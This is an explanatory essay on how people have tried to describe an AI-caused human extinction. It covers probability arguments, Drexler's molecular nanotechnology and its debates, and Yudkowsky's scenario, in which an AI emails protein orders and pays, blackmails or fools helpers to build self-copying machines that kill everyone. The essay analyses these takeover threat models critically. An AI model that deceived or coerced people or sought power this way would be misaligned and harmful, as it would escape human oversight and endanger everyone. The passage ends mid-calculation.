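# Explaining how a superintelligent AI could kill humanity without sounding like science fiction

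## The question "how would it kill us?" and the two ways to answer it

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, but the leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a human can. Some researchers, including some at those companies, warn that later systems could kill everyone. People who hear this usually ask how. Answers such as self-copying molecular machines, engineered diseases and swarms of drones tend to sound like science fiction, and many people stop listening.

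The worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing in their goals by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts a large network until its behaviour scores well. Good scores in training don't establish what the system will aim at once it is far more capable and has options it never had before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, makes its case in *The Problem*. *The Problem* compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who ate well, but humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them until they invented junk food.

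A wrong goal may be only a nuisance in a weak system, but MIRI gives three reasons to think it would be fatal in a superintelligence. First, land, water, sunlight and air are useful for almost any goal, and humans need them. Second, humans could build another superintelligence with different goals, so an AI could prevent a possible rival by removing them. Third, even an AI with nothing to fear from people might make the Earth uninhabitable through the heat and waste of its fast-growing industry. MIRI compares humans to the crabgrass on a construction site, which is destroyed without malice.

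Estimates of the danger vary widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade, NDTV reported in September 2026. He added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he is concerned about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Forecasters often put the chance between 0 and 10% by 2100, according to Scientific American.

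### Why listeners ask for a mechanism

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step story of how an AI could gain control of the world or kill its people. Listeners nearly always ask about death, but some writers care mainly about control. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, for example, describes the threat as AI systems "disempowering humans entirely".

The question is reasonable, just as someone who hears that a bridge is unsafe would want to know which part will fail, both to check the claim and so that engineers can fix it. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people can do much less about a danger if they do not know "how exactly" it would kill them. Fortune (2026) similarly criticized a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic brought the claim to a mass audience, for being vague and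 giving regulators and the public no specific examples to act on. Coxon's post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), then asked how AI would do it, "exactly".

The question "how would it kill us?" often gets mixed up with the question of whether superintelligence will exist at all. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, raises the second in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He objects that the people who warn about superintelligence never explain how anyone would build it, and likens them to a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. A listener can grant that superintelligence will exist and still want to know how a system in a data centre could kill everyone.

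### "It would find a way"

People who give the general answer don't name a method. MIRI writes that "Predicting the specifics of what an ASI would do seems impossible today" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The usual supporting argument is an analogy to chess. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, the strongest chess program, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict which moves it will play. Stuart Russell, an AI textbook author whom MIRI quotes, asks his audience to extend the idea to the whole world. Others use the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen instead of a chess program.

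The argument is right that we can be confident about a result without knowing how it will come about. But in chess that confidence comes from a huge record of games played under fixed rules from equal starting positions. There is no such record for superintelligences against civilisations, and the sides would not start equal, since humans would begin with control of the factories, the armies and the power switches.

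So a lot depends on how much power intelligence gives. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* traces part of the disagreement to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This makes power part of what intelligence means, so a superintelligence wins more or less by definition. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, uses the word differently. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* he objects that even a very intelligent machine would run into planning permissions, court cases and protesters.

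MIRI's reply is about speed. It asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, which comes to roughly two centuries of thought every week. It concedes that experiments take time and that technology would not advance ten thousand times as fast, but it still expects such a nation to defeat ours, for the same reason a modern army would defeat a medieval one. A reader who accepts that picture probably doesn't need a specific scenario and won't see planning law as much of an obstacle. To a reader who doesn't accept it, the general answer offers nothing to examine and sounds like a dodge. Walsh calls this an "annoying catch-22 paradox", since only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a similarly general answer on the podcast Clearer Thinking, then conceded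 that it was "maybe too abstract" and listed "how would they kill us?" among the basic questions people start from.

### Naming a method, and the arithmetic of detail

A specific answer gives the listener a claim to check and possibly reject. The forum post describes a typical exchange in which somebody proposes that AIs could kill everyone with nanobots, somebody else explains why nanobots are implausible, and the first person replies that this misses the point. The exchange then repeats with another weapon. Walsh complains in his commentary about the answer that names no method, but when he goes through several answers that do name one, he finds "good news" in nearly all of them.

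Some simple probability explains why detailed stories are so exposed. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that events go exactly as told is the product of the ten figures:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening in full, even though every step is a good bet. At 90% a step the chance is still only 35%, and with twenty steps at 80% it falls to about 1%. A critic who persuades a listener that just one of the original ten steps deserves 20% instead of 80% brings the total below 3%.

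The 11% is the chance of that exact story. The chance of the outcome can be a good deal higher, because an AI whose sixth step failed might try something else, and Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that many routes lead to the same end. But the outcome can't be more likely than a condition that every route requires. Every story in this family needs a misaligned AI capable of acting against humanity, so a person who gives that a 2% chance can't consistently put the outcome above 2%, however many stories they hear. Neither the multiplication nor a single vivid scenario is therefore a good basis for judging the danger.

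In *Resources for Part II*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that each choice in a takeover story may look plausible alone, but it doesn't take many such choices to make the particular path very unlikely. They wrote a story anyway because some people find the danger much more real when they vividly imagine one path to ruin, as they explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*

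Each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. People can even rate a detailed story as more probable than a simpler one that it implies, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A listener who pictures the scenario may be more convinced than the odds justify, and one who checks each step will find the weak one and reject the whole story. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the real future would be full of odd details that no reader would believe, just as a listener in 1925 would not have believed the present. They describe their own story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

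Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes further obstacles, which he calls persuasion paradoxes. The strongest argument for the danger would be a concrete, checkable pathway to extinction, but publishing one would give people instructions for causing it. A pathway that a human can describe in full also does not, by definition, require a superhuman mind, so any example a human gives leaves out the superhuman ability it is meant to illustrate. And a really convincing argument would probably change what people do and so help avert the disaster. Nielsen reports an AI investor's complaint that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go badly. He understands the frustration but still thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

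A sceptic can fairly reply that someone with no mechanism would offer the same excuse. Nielsen more or less grants this when he says the obstacles exist whether the fears are well founded or "total baloney".

### Bad communication or thin support

Listeners who don't believe a takeover scenario may be discounting a sound warning because it resembles films and novels, or they may be right to be skeptical because the evidence is thin.

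Yudkowsky and Soares blame the resemblance to science fiction. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they point out that fiction can mislead people who assume it is false as well as people who assume it is true. Their example is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs. If President Roosevelt had come across the idea there, he might have dismissed the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent him in 1939. He actually responded by setting up a committee on uranium, so the mistake in this example is hypothetical. The example also shows that an idea from science fiction can be taken seriously when the right people vouch for it.

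*Facing AI extinction* (2023) is a New Scientist comment piece by a researcher with ten years in the field. It describes AI researchers as too quick to treat outsiders who raised the danger as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, when the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. This is one insider's recollection. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly dismiss the entire risk along with it, including the risk of people using AI to do harm.

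Some writers also think the extinction scenarios are thinly supported. The forum post quotes Dubber and Lazar, who complained in 2025 that researchers mostly describe the risk of losing control of AI in "comparatively vague and a priori terms". Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review sees no realistic pathway to extinction grounded in present-day AI. That objection is weaker than it seems, since Hubinger also thinks present models carry little risk, and the disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet. Nielsen's view seems the least welcome to sceptics and believers alike, because he thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. He puts this down to the intrinsic difficulty of the problem, and says people fall back on "vibe and tribe". If he is right, thin evidence is a reason to doubt the scenarios, but not a reason to be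 confident that nothing will happen.

The two explanations predict different reactions. If the problem is communication, a version without the exotic technology should persuade people who rejected the earlier one, and specialists who look past the genre should find the mechanism sound. If the problem is weak support, specialists will keep finding the same gaps however the story is told. A single scenario could have both problems. Persuading people is also weak evidence that a scenario is sound, since a well-told story can be believed more than it deserves.

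Some of the disbelief may also come from a habit that has little to do with AI or films. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggested that people reason roughly that if a claim were true it would change everything, but it is not obviously true, and changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must be false. They then use whatever argument is at hand, such as demanding a precise mathematical model, which they would never demand for their other worries. Alexander notices himself doing this with falling sperm counts, collapsing fertility and dying bees. Hardly anyone thinks dying bees are science fiction, which suggests that explaining AI risk more plainly would not remove all of the disbelief.

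He has some sympathy for the habit. Without it, he argues, societies would have upended themselves dozens of times over disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a truly serious global response would have been far worse. His counterexample is the early weeks of COVID-19, when the disease was still confined to China and commentators called the threat speculative. The United States was then caught unprepared. He offers no rule for telling such cases apart and relies on practical judgement. He thinks the world invests too little in preventing catastrophes, and that AI deserves more worry than sperm counts do, partly because people would have to act before a superintelligence existed. He also imagines a sceptic replying that he took up AI as a cause in his twenties, when everyone needs one, and now finds a second cause inconvenient.

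The differences between seven attempts to answer the question, made from the 1980s to September 2026, help to separate bad communication from weak support. Eric Drexler's molecular nanotechnology gave later writers a mechanism, and Yudkowsky based his best-known example on it. Karnofsky's scenario needed neither superintelligence nor new weapons. The engineered pandemic is included because outsiders tested it. A team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, began as sceptics and, as one of them wrote in Scientific American, asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. *AI 2027* dated its steps, which lets readers check them, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warned that its story was not a prediction. The last attempt is the press coverage that followed the resignation of Coxon, who himself said that specific scenarios are hard to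 convey. Experiments on vivid and detailed stories, most of them unrelated to AI, help to check how these attempts affected their audiences.

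## Drexler's molecular nanotechnology and how it came to be called science fiction

The tiny machines in many takeover scenarios go back to *Engines of Creation*, a popular book by Eric Drexler, an engineer who was then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Drexler (1986) proposed devices the size of large molecules, which he called assemblers. Chemists usually make a new compound by mixing the ingredients and letting heat and chance bring them together. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule at the end of a mechanical arm, carry it to a chosen spot and press it there until a bond formed. Advocates call this method mechanosynthesis, and the wider programme molecular nanotechnology.

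In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) sums up the book's vision as perfectly precise manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality, and the settlement of the solar system. Critics have often held Drexler to a line about building almost anything the laws of nature allow. But he also wrote in the same book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", as his followers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

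Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He spends seven chapters on the physics, including thermal vibration and energy loss, before turning to machine parts. The main design is a desktop factory, which replaces his earlier free-floating assembler. Small organic molecules enter the factory in solution, the first machines sort and orient them, and successive stages of larger machinery join small parts into bigger ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the factory's output as one object of about a kilogram every hour.

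That output requires an enormous number of arms. A 2015 review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which also appeared as GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, lists the performance Drexler expected, including at least a million mechanosynthetic operations per second for each device. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, then making a kilogram in an hour takes

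5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices

working side by side. Nobody could make that many arms one at a time. The first few would have to help make more, so some form of self-copying is very hard to leave out of the proposal.

The choice of material also follows from the physics. Everything at this scale shakes. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm about 100 nanometres long, made from a few million atoms, which must hold its tip steady to within a small fraction of an atom's width. If the arm behaves like a spring, the typical size of its wobble is

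σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the absolute temperature, k is the stiffness of the arm and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. That is small next to the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms in diamond. With a hundredth of that stiffness the wobble is 0.2 nanometres, and the tip could easily hit the wrong atom.

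This explains the interest in diamond, which is extremely stiff. In *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, Drexler favours "diamondoid" structures for their predictability, stability and control of position despite thermal vibration. The word causes some confusion because most chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while nanotechnology advocates use it for almost any stiff, densely bonded solid, even sapphire, which contains no carbon.

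### Doubling and grey goo

Drexler argued in *Nanosystems* that production systems could double themselves in less than 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours. Suppose a one-kilogram factory does this, and every copy does the same. After n doublings there are 2ⁿ kilograms of factory. Thirty doublings take about three and a half days and give roughly a million tonnes. Another twenty take a little over two days, and by then the total is

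2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms

or roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth. For most of the week the growth would look like a local problem.

The calculation assumes that raw materials, energy and space never run short. Algae can also double in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a kilogram of algae would reach the same mass in fifty days, but it never does, because light and nutrients run out and other creatures eat it. A self-copying machine would have to escape such limits, and the calculation is no evidence that it could.

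In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler thought self-copying assemblers might wipe out life. He imagined artificial plants crowding out real ones, and tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduced the living world to dust within days. This scenario was called grey goo, and he concluded that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accident with such assemblers. He was already worried about AI too, and wrote in the chapter on dangers, as Baum quotes it, that replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" both threatened life on Earth.

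The popular image of nanotechnology spread much further than the physics behind it. A review on the website Fourmilab recalls that the popular media quickly filled with talk of nanobots in the bloodstream and, from gloomier writers, grey goo. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an alarmed essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller in which a swarm of self-copying particles escapes from a desert laboratory and hunts people. After that, someone who heard a serious warning about self-copying machines could easily have first met the idea in a novel.

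### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped molecules of pure carbon. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him interested in nanotechnology, but by 2001 he was arguing in print that assemblers could not work.

Richard Smalley had two objections to Drexler's assemblers. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them, and the fingers, also made of atoms, would not fit into the space. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it, so the tool could not reliably release it.

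Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that none of his designs had fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without gripping atoms one by one. His assemblers would likewise position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are held in place by bonds to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and a machine that works in water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley asked him to describe it.

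Drexler answered that he was proposing a factory, while Smalley was still picturing a living thing. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, as liquid and random motion do in a flask. A tool that keeps a reactive molecule away from everything except its target prevents most unwanted reactions. If a combination still gives the wrong product, the engineer can pick another. In the last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

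The claim about water was the weakest part of Smalley's case, because chemists make plenty of things without water. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse this argument for it. Smalley's point about the short list was much stronger, because Drexler could answer it only with calculations, and only experiments can show how many reactions a mechanical tool can carry out reliably. None of the specialists Open Philanthropy spoke to in 2015 suggested that the exchange had settled the matter.

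Smalley also thought that talk of runaway machines, which he had called a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream", put public support for nanotechnology at risk. He ended his last letter by describing essays that students had written before a talk he gave to about 700 of them. In nearly half of the essays he read, the students assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were worried about them. He blamed Drexler and the people around him for scaring children. Drexler thought that false assurances that such machines were impossible would eventually fail, and that researchers would then face a much worse backlash.

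### What happened to the word and the money

Drexler had used "nanotechnology" to mean what assemblers would make possible. By 2003 so many other activities were called nanotechnology that he had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing". The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the field by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, so the term can cover products such as stain-resistant trousers.

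According to The New Atlantis (2004), lawmakers in Washington who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing, the word's older meaning, and believed they were investing in it. Meanwhile, an advocate of the more modest kind of nanotechnology dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies". KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) describes US policy at the time as excluding molecular assembly. The 2015 federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort there on Drexler's goal. Scientists working on coatings and nanotubes had an obvious interest in keeping their field from being associated with grey goo, whether or not the underlying chemistry was sound.

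The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, dismissed Drexler's machines in its 2004 report on nanotechnology. Its working group had found no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that they could exist, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. But the group had not researched the question thoroughly. Open Philanthropy found that the report spent only two pages on it, drawing on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Those pages also seem to be about free-floating assemblers more than factories.

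A committee of the US National Academies reassessed Drexler's proposal in 2006 and was more careful. It identified no specific flaw in his calculations but declined to rely on them, because no experiments had shown what speeds and error rates such machines could reach. It recommended funding such experiments. In effect, the committee judged the proposal unsupported rather than refuted, a distinction people easily miss once an idea has appeared in a thriller.

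By then Drexler himself had moved away from the grey goo scenario. His letters to Smalley describe factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 1986 he had warned about accidents, but in 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately. He and Phoenix still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but they expected other dangers to be more likely and to come sooner. Their main concern was that factories able to copy themselves would let a country or a small group produce new weapons cheaply and in large numbers.

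Drexler's retreat from roaming, self-copying machines to factories makes technical sense. A factory can keep its delicate chemistry in a sealed vacuum and receive purified ingredients. A roaming machine would have to carry its own vacuum and find ingredients in dirt or seawater while copying itself faster than bacteria do. Much of the ridicule was therefore aimed at a version of the idea that Drexler no longer defended. The factory version was easier to defend, but no experiment had yet supported it.

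### What happened in the laboratory

Freitas and Merkle set out to change that. From 2000 they built up the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group that had 25 participants at 13 institutions by 2010. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a plan to learn to build diamond parts by mechanosynthesis, then assemble the parts under computer control, then run millions of assembly lines in parallel, and to write software for designing the machines along the way. The group hoped to do the first three by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It had very little money for this. It valued the time and equipment that went into the work at about $200,000 a year until 2007 and about $800,000 a year for the next three years.

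Nearly all the early work was calculation. One simulation tested a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The difficult step is releasing the pair, much as Smalley had said. The pair is chemically bonded to the tool, and once it has also bonded to the diamond, pulling the tool away can break either set of bonds. In this simulation the pair had less energy if it stayed on the tool, so it tended to come away with it. A tool with germanium atoms at the crucial corners failed to leave the pair behind in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper, using more advanced simulations, reported that the germanium tool worked every time. The two results for the germanium tool differ so much that it is hard to trust either very much.

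Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, argued in 2004 that even the most basic of the proposed reactions was close to impossible in practice. He agreed to try it on real diamond anyway, and a British research council funded five years of experiments from 2008. His group worked on diamond for about ten months and got a few poorly resolved images.

The problems were mostly practical. The microscope's probe needs a known arrangement of atoms at its tip, and the tip often gets damaged. On silicon, a researcher can repair it by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is much harder, so the researcher has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also laborious to prepare. Without sharp images, nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had landed. Moriarty's group switched to silicon and did better, using the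 tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch on the surface, but did not place any carbon. After about 2013, the diamond work almost disappeared from the scientific literature.

The work continued at Nanofactory Corporation, where some of the same people worked. The company became CBN Nano Technologies after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers for the company.

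A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface, and the exact arrangement of atoms on the tip is often uncertain. CBN's researchers inverted this setup and used molecules of known structure as the tips. The molecules stand on a surface, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule produces an image of the chip and can also react with it. In the first experiments, such molecules pulled single hydrogen atoms off silicon in 27 of 28 attempts.

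Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add carbon to a hydrogen-covered silicon surface. They removed two hydrogen atoms at a chosen place, leaving two reactive spots. They then used a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from the tool, exposing a pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage at zero, they brought the two surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each step. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the surfaces apart, which broke the carbon's bond to a germanium atom in the tool and left the pair on the silicon.

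This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team placed nine pairs in an X and added new pairs to ones already on the surface to make chains of four carbon atoms. Success fell to 27 of 32 attempts for the last step of the most complicated pattern. Calculation alone would not have predicted such good results, because Cowie and colleagues estimate that the two competing bonds are almost equally strong and that the one that has to break is very slightly stronger.

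Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on silicon without a hydrogen layer. It deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the cargo more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Damian Allis, a co-author who had spent 22 years on the theory, said that Wikipedia had called mechanosynthesis hypothetical "until this morning" (Future Timeline, 2026).

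Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that "fat" and "sticky" fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least for these reactions. Biostasis is a cryonics newsletter, and its readers have a stake in the answer because they hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies. The argument still seems right for the reactions tested, since a tool can hold and release a carbon fragment, and a chemist can change which reaction happens by redesigning the tool. Smalley's list now has some entries but is still very short.

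These experiments are still very far from a nanofactory. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, while a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵. Each tool molecule delivers only one pair of atoms, so the researchers have to move to a fresh one each time. They placed the carbon on silicon in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. By the formula above, an arm at that temperature wobbles only about a ninth as much as at room temperature. The silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which is still extremely cold.

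Errors would also accumulate. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, ten steps in a row all succeed about 48% of the time, and a hundred steps succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Researchers can inspect the surface and correct some mistakes, and Blue and colleagues removed a few stray silicon atoms this way. But a factory that performs a million operations a second could not stop to take a picture after each one. The apparatus also has no part that makes copies of itself.

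### What living cells show

Nobody has demonstrated a route to Drexler's factory or proved it impossible. Open Philanthropy spoke to five people who knew the subject, including Drexler, Moriarty and the physicist Richard Jones, another critic. Looking past the grey goo, they generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, though several doubted particular parts of it. Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Most of the gaps they found remain.

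Advocates can cite living cells as major evidence, because cells already contain molecular machines and copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered, self-copying factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Inside them, ribosomes read genetic instructions and build the proteins they specify. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps a second.

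The supplement then argues that an intelligent designer could do much better. Proteins hold their folded shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution ended up with them because small random changes to a loosely held structure often produce something useful, while changes to a tightly bonded one rarely do. An engineer who can plan several changes at once doesn't need that looseness.

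This is a good argument that evolution has not exhausted what is possible. It doesn't establish that the stiff, dry machines in *Nanosystems* would work, because every self-copying machine we know of is soft and wet. Softness is also useful, since many enzymes change shape to grip a molecule, react with it and release it. A designer who replaces protein with something rigid has to find another way to do this. Biology most directly supports the possibility of something like an improved microbe.

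Drexler's preferred route now starts much closer to biology. He told Open Philanthropy about a kind of 3D printer, made from biological molecules, that would work in liquid and build objects out of similar molecules. Later generations would use such soft machines to make harder ones, leading eventually to machines that work outside water. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, Drexler (2015) presented positioning devices as a platform that could handle a widening range of chemistry. AI programs already design new proteins, which should help with the first stage. Nobody has yet taken the step from soft machines to hard ones, which is the part of the plan Jones doubts.

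Some of Drexler's early admirers no longer expect the hard machines he described. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, read *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was persuaded by it. In a July 2026 update to his web page *Nanotechnology* (1995), he writes that molecular technology has kept improving but has turned out wetter and more "chemical" than Drexler imagined, even in work by people Drexler inspired. He doesn't blame this on stupidity or prejudice among scientists. He still strongly recommends the book as a model of serious speculation, and thinks real nanotechnology would have come later without it, or not at all.

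Drexler and Phoenix thought in 2015 that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial money and agreement on how to proceed. The field got neither on that scale. The other three interviewees expected it to take longer. All five thought the technology would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government pursued it in secret. They were judging research done by humans, whereas in the arguments that an AI could use nanotechnology to kill everyone, a superintelligence does the research.

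## Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example and the phrase "diamondoid bacteria"

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a hypothetical AI that carries out Drexler's project. The AI first learns to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails orders to commercial laboratories, which post the molecules to someone the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled. That person combines them without knowing what they are for. The result is a crude molecular machine that follows instructions. It builds a better machine, which builds a better one, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week. The published version is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

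A week is a long time for a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person. It amounts to

1,000,000 weeks ÷ 52 weeks per year ≈ 19,000 years

of thought. Yudkowsky wrote that with so long to consider the matter he might well find a better method, but that he wasn't smart enough to say what it was. At the ten-thousandfold speed-up in MIRI's argument, the week's thinking shrinks to about two centuries. Neither figure makes the post arrive sooner. Laboratories take days to fill an order, so the week has room for perhaps two attempts, and the proteins have to work almost first time.

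Yudkowsky wanted to show that an AI without hands could still gain the means to act on the physical world. He wrote that once it could build things at the molecular scale and at its own speed, it would not need robot armies or subtle economic pressure. He also wanted AI designers to be pessimistic. He called absolute power a "conservative engineering assumption", because a design that would hurt people if the AI had magic is a bad design anyway. How likely the example is hardly matters for this purpose, just as an engineer can sensibly test a vault against better tools than any real burglar has.

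Yudkowsky kept telling the story, with small changes, for more than fifteen years. The best-known version is in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He introduced the list as "individual rants" and told readers who did not know the basic arguments to start elsewhere. This version keeps the email order and the unwitting helper, but they now lead to "diamondoid bacteria", which live on sunlight and the elements in air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. He wrote that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

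In 2023 he spoke to a much wider audience at the TED conference. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he explained that the organisers had invited him at short notice and that he had six minutes and no slides. In the questions afterwards he used the example of an air conditioner, which would surprise people who did not know how temperature depends on pressure. He said he could describe more and more advanced things that a superintelligence might do, but that the description "gets harder and harder to follow". He then moved from superhuman persuasion to synthetic biology to "covalently-bonded" versions of living things, which probably few people in the hall could picture, let alone check.

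### What a lower-bound example has to show

*AGI Ruin* calls the email story a "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's argument needs only one method that would work, and he uses nanotechnology as that method. A superintelligence that found a better one would be even more dangerous. He chose nanotechnology because people had already analysed it in detail, and he thinks their analysis gives safe minimum figures for what such machines could do.

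The argument depends on the machines being physically possible and deadly enough, and on a superintelligence being able to build them with whatever it has to hand before people stop it. Drexler's calculations are about what finished machines could do. They give very little indication of how long the first one would take to build or how many attempts would fail first, so more physics won't persuade a listener who doubts that a superintelligence could build them in time.

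The term "lower bound" also suggests that the example is modest. Nanotechnology may well seem cautious to someone who found *Nanosystems* convincing, but to most other people it is the most extravagant claim in the argument.

*AGI Ruin* doesn't depend on the example. The next item on the list also mentions an AI that builds a smarter AI, and one that treats people as "manipulable machinery". Nanotechnology appears again when Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds a safe AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His illustration is an AI that uses tiny machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it slightly overestimates what the job would take. He meant the first example as a minimum and the second as a mild exaggeration, but some readers understandably took them as forecasts.

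### Algae, ribosomes and the argument from biology

The fullest defence of the example is the argument from algae and ribosomes in the 2025 online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Ribosomes make only proteins, but some of those proteins make other things, including bone and wood. The supplement argues from this that an AI could order proteins by email and use them to make machines out of something harder.

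The supplement then argues that natural selection is a poor engineer. The nerve that works a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, round a large artery near the heart and back up again, about fifteen feet in all, because the layout made sense in fish and evolution never went back to redo it. Evolution is also slow. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage s, and it does spread through a population of N, the number of generations it needs is roughly

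t ≈ 2 ln N ÷ s

For an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000 that comes to 768 generations, the figure in the supplement. (For a population of a million it gives 2,763, which is the answer for an advantage of 1%. At 3% the formula gives about 920. The slip doesn't hurt the argument.) Changes that help only in combination are harder still. If five genes are each present in a tenth of the population, they come together by chance in

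0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

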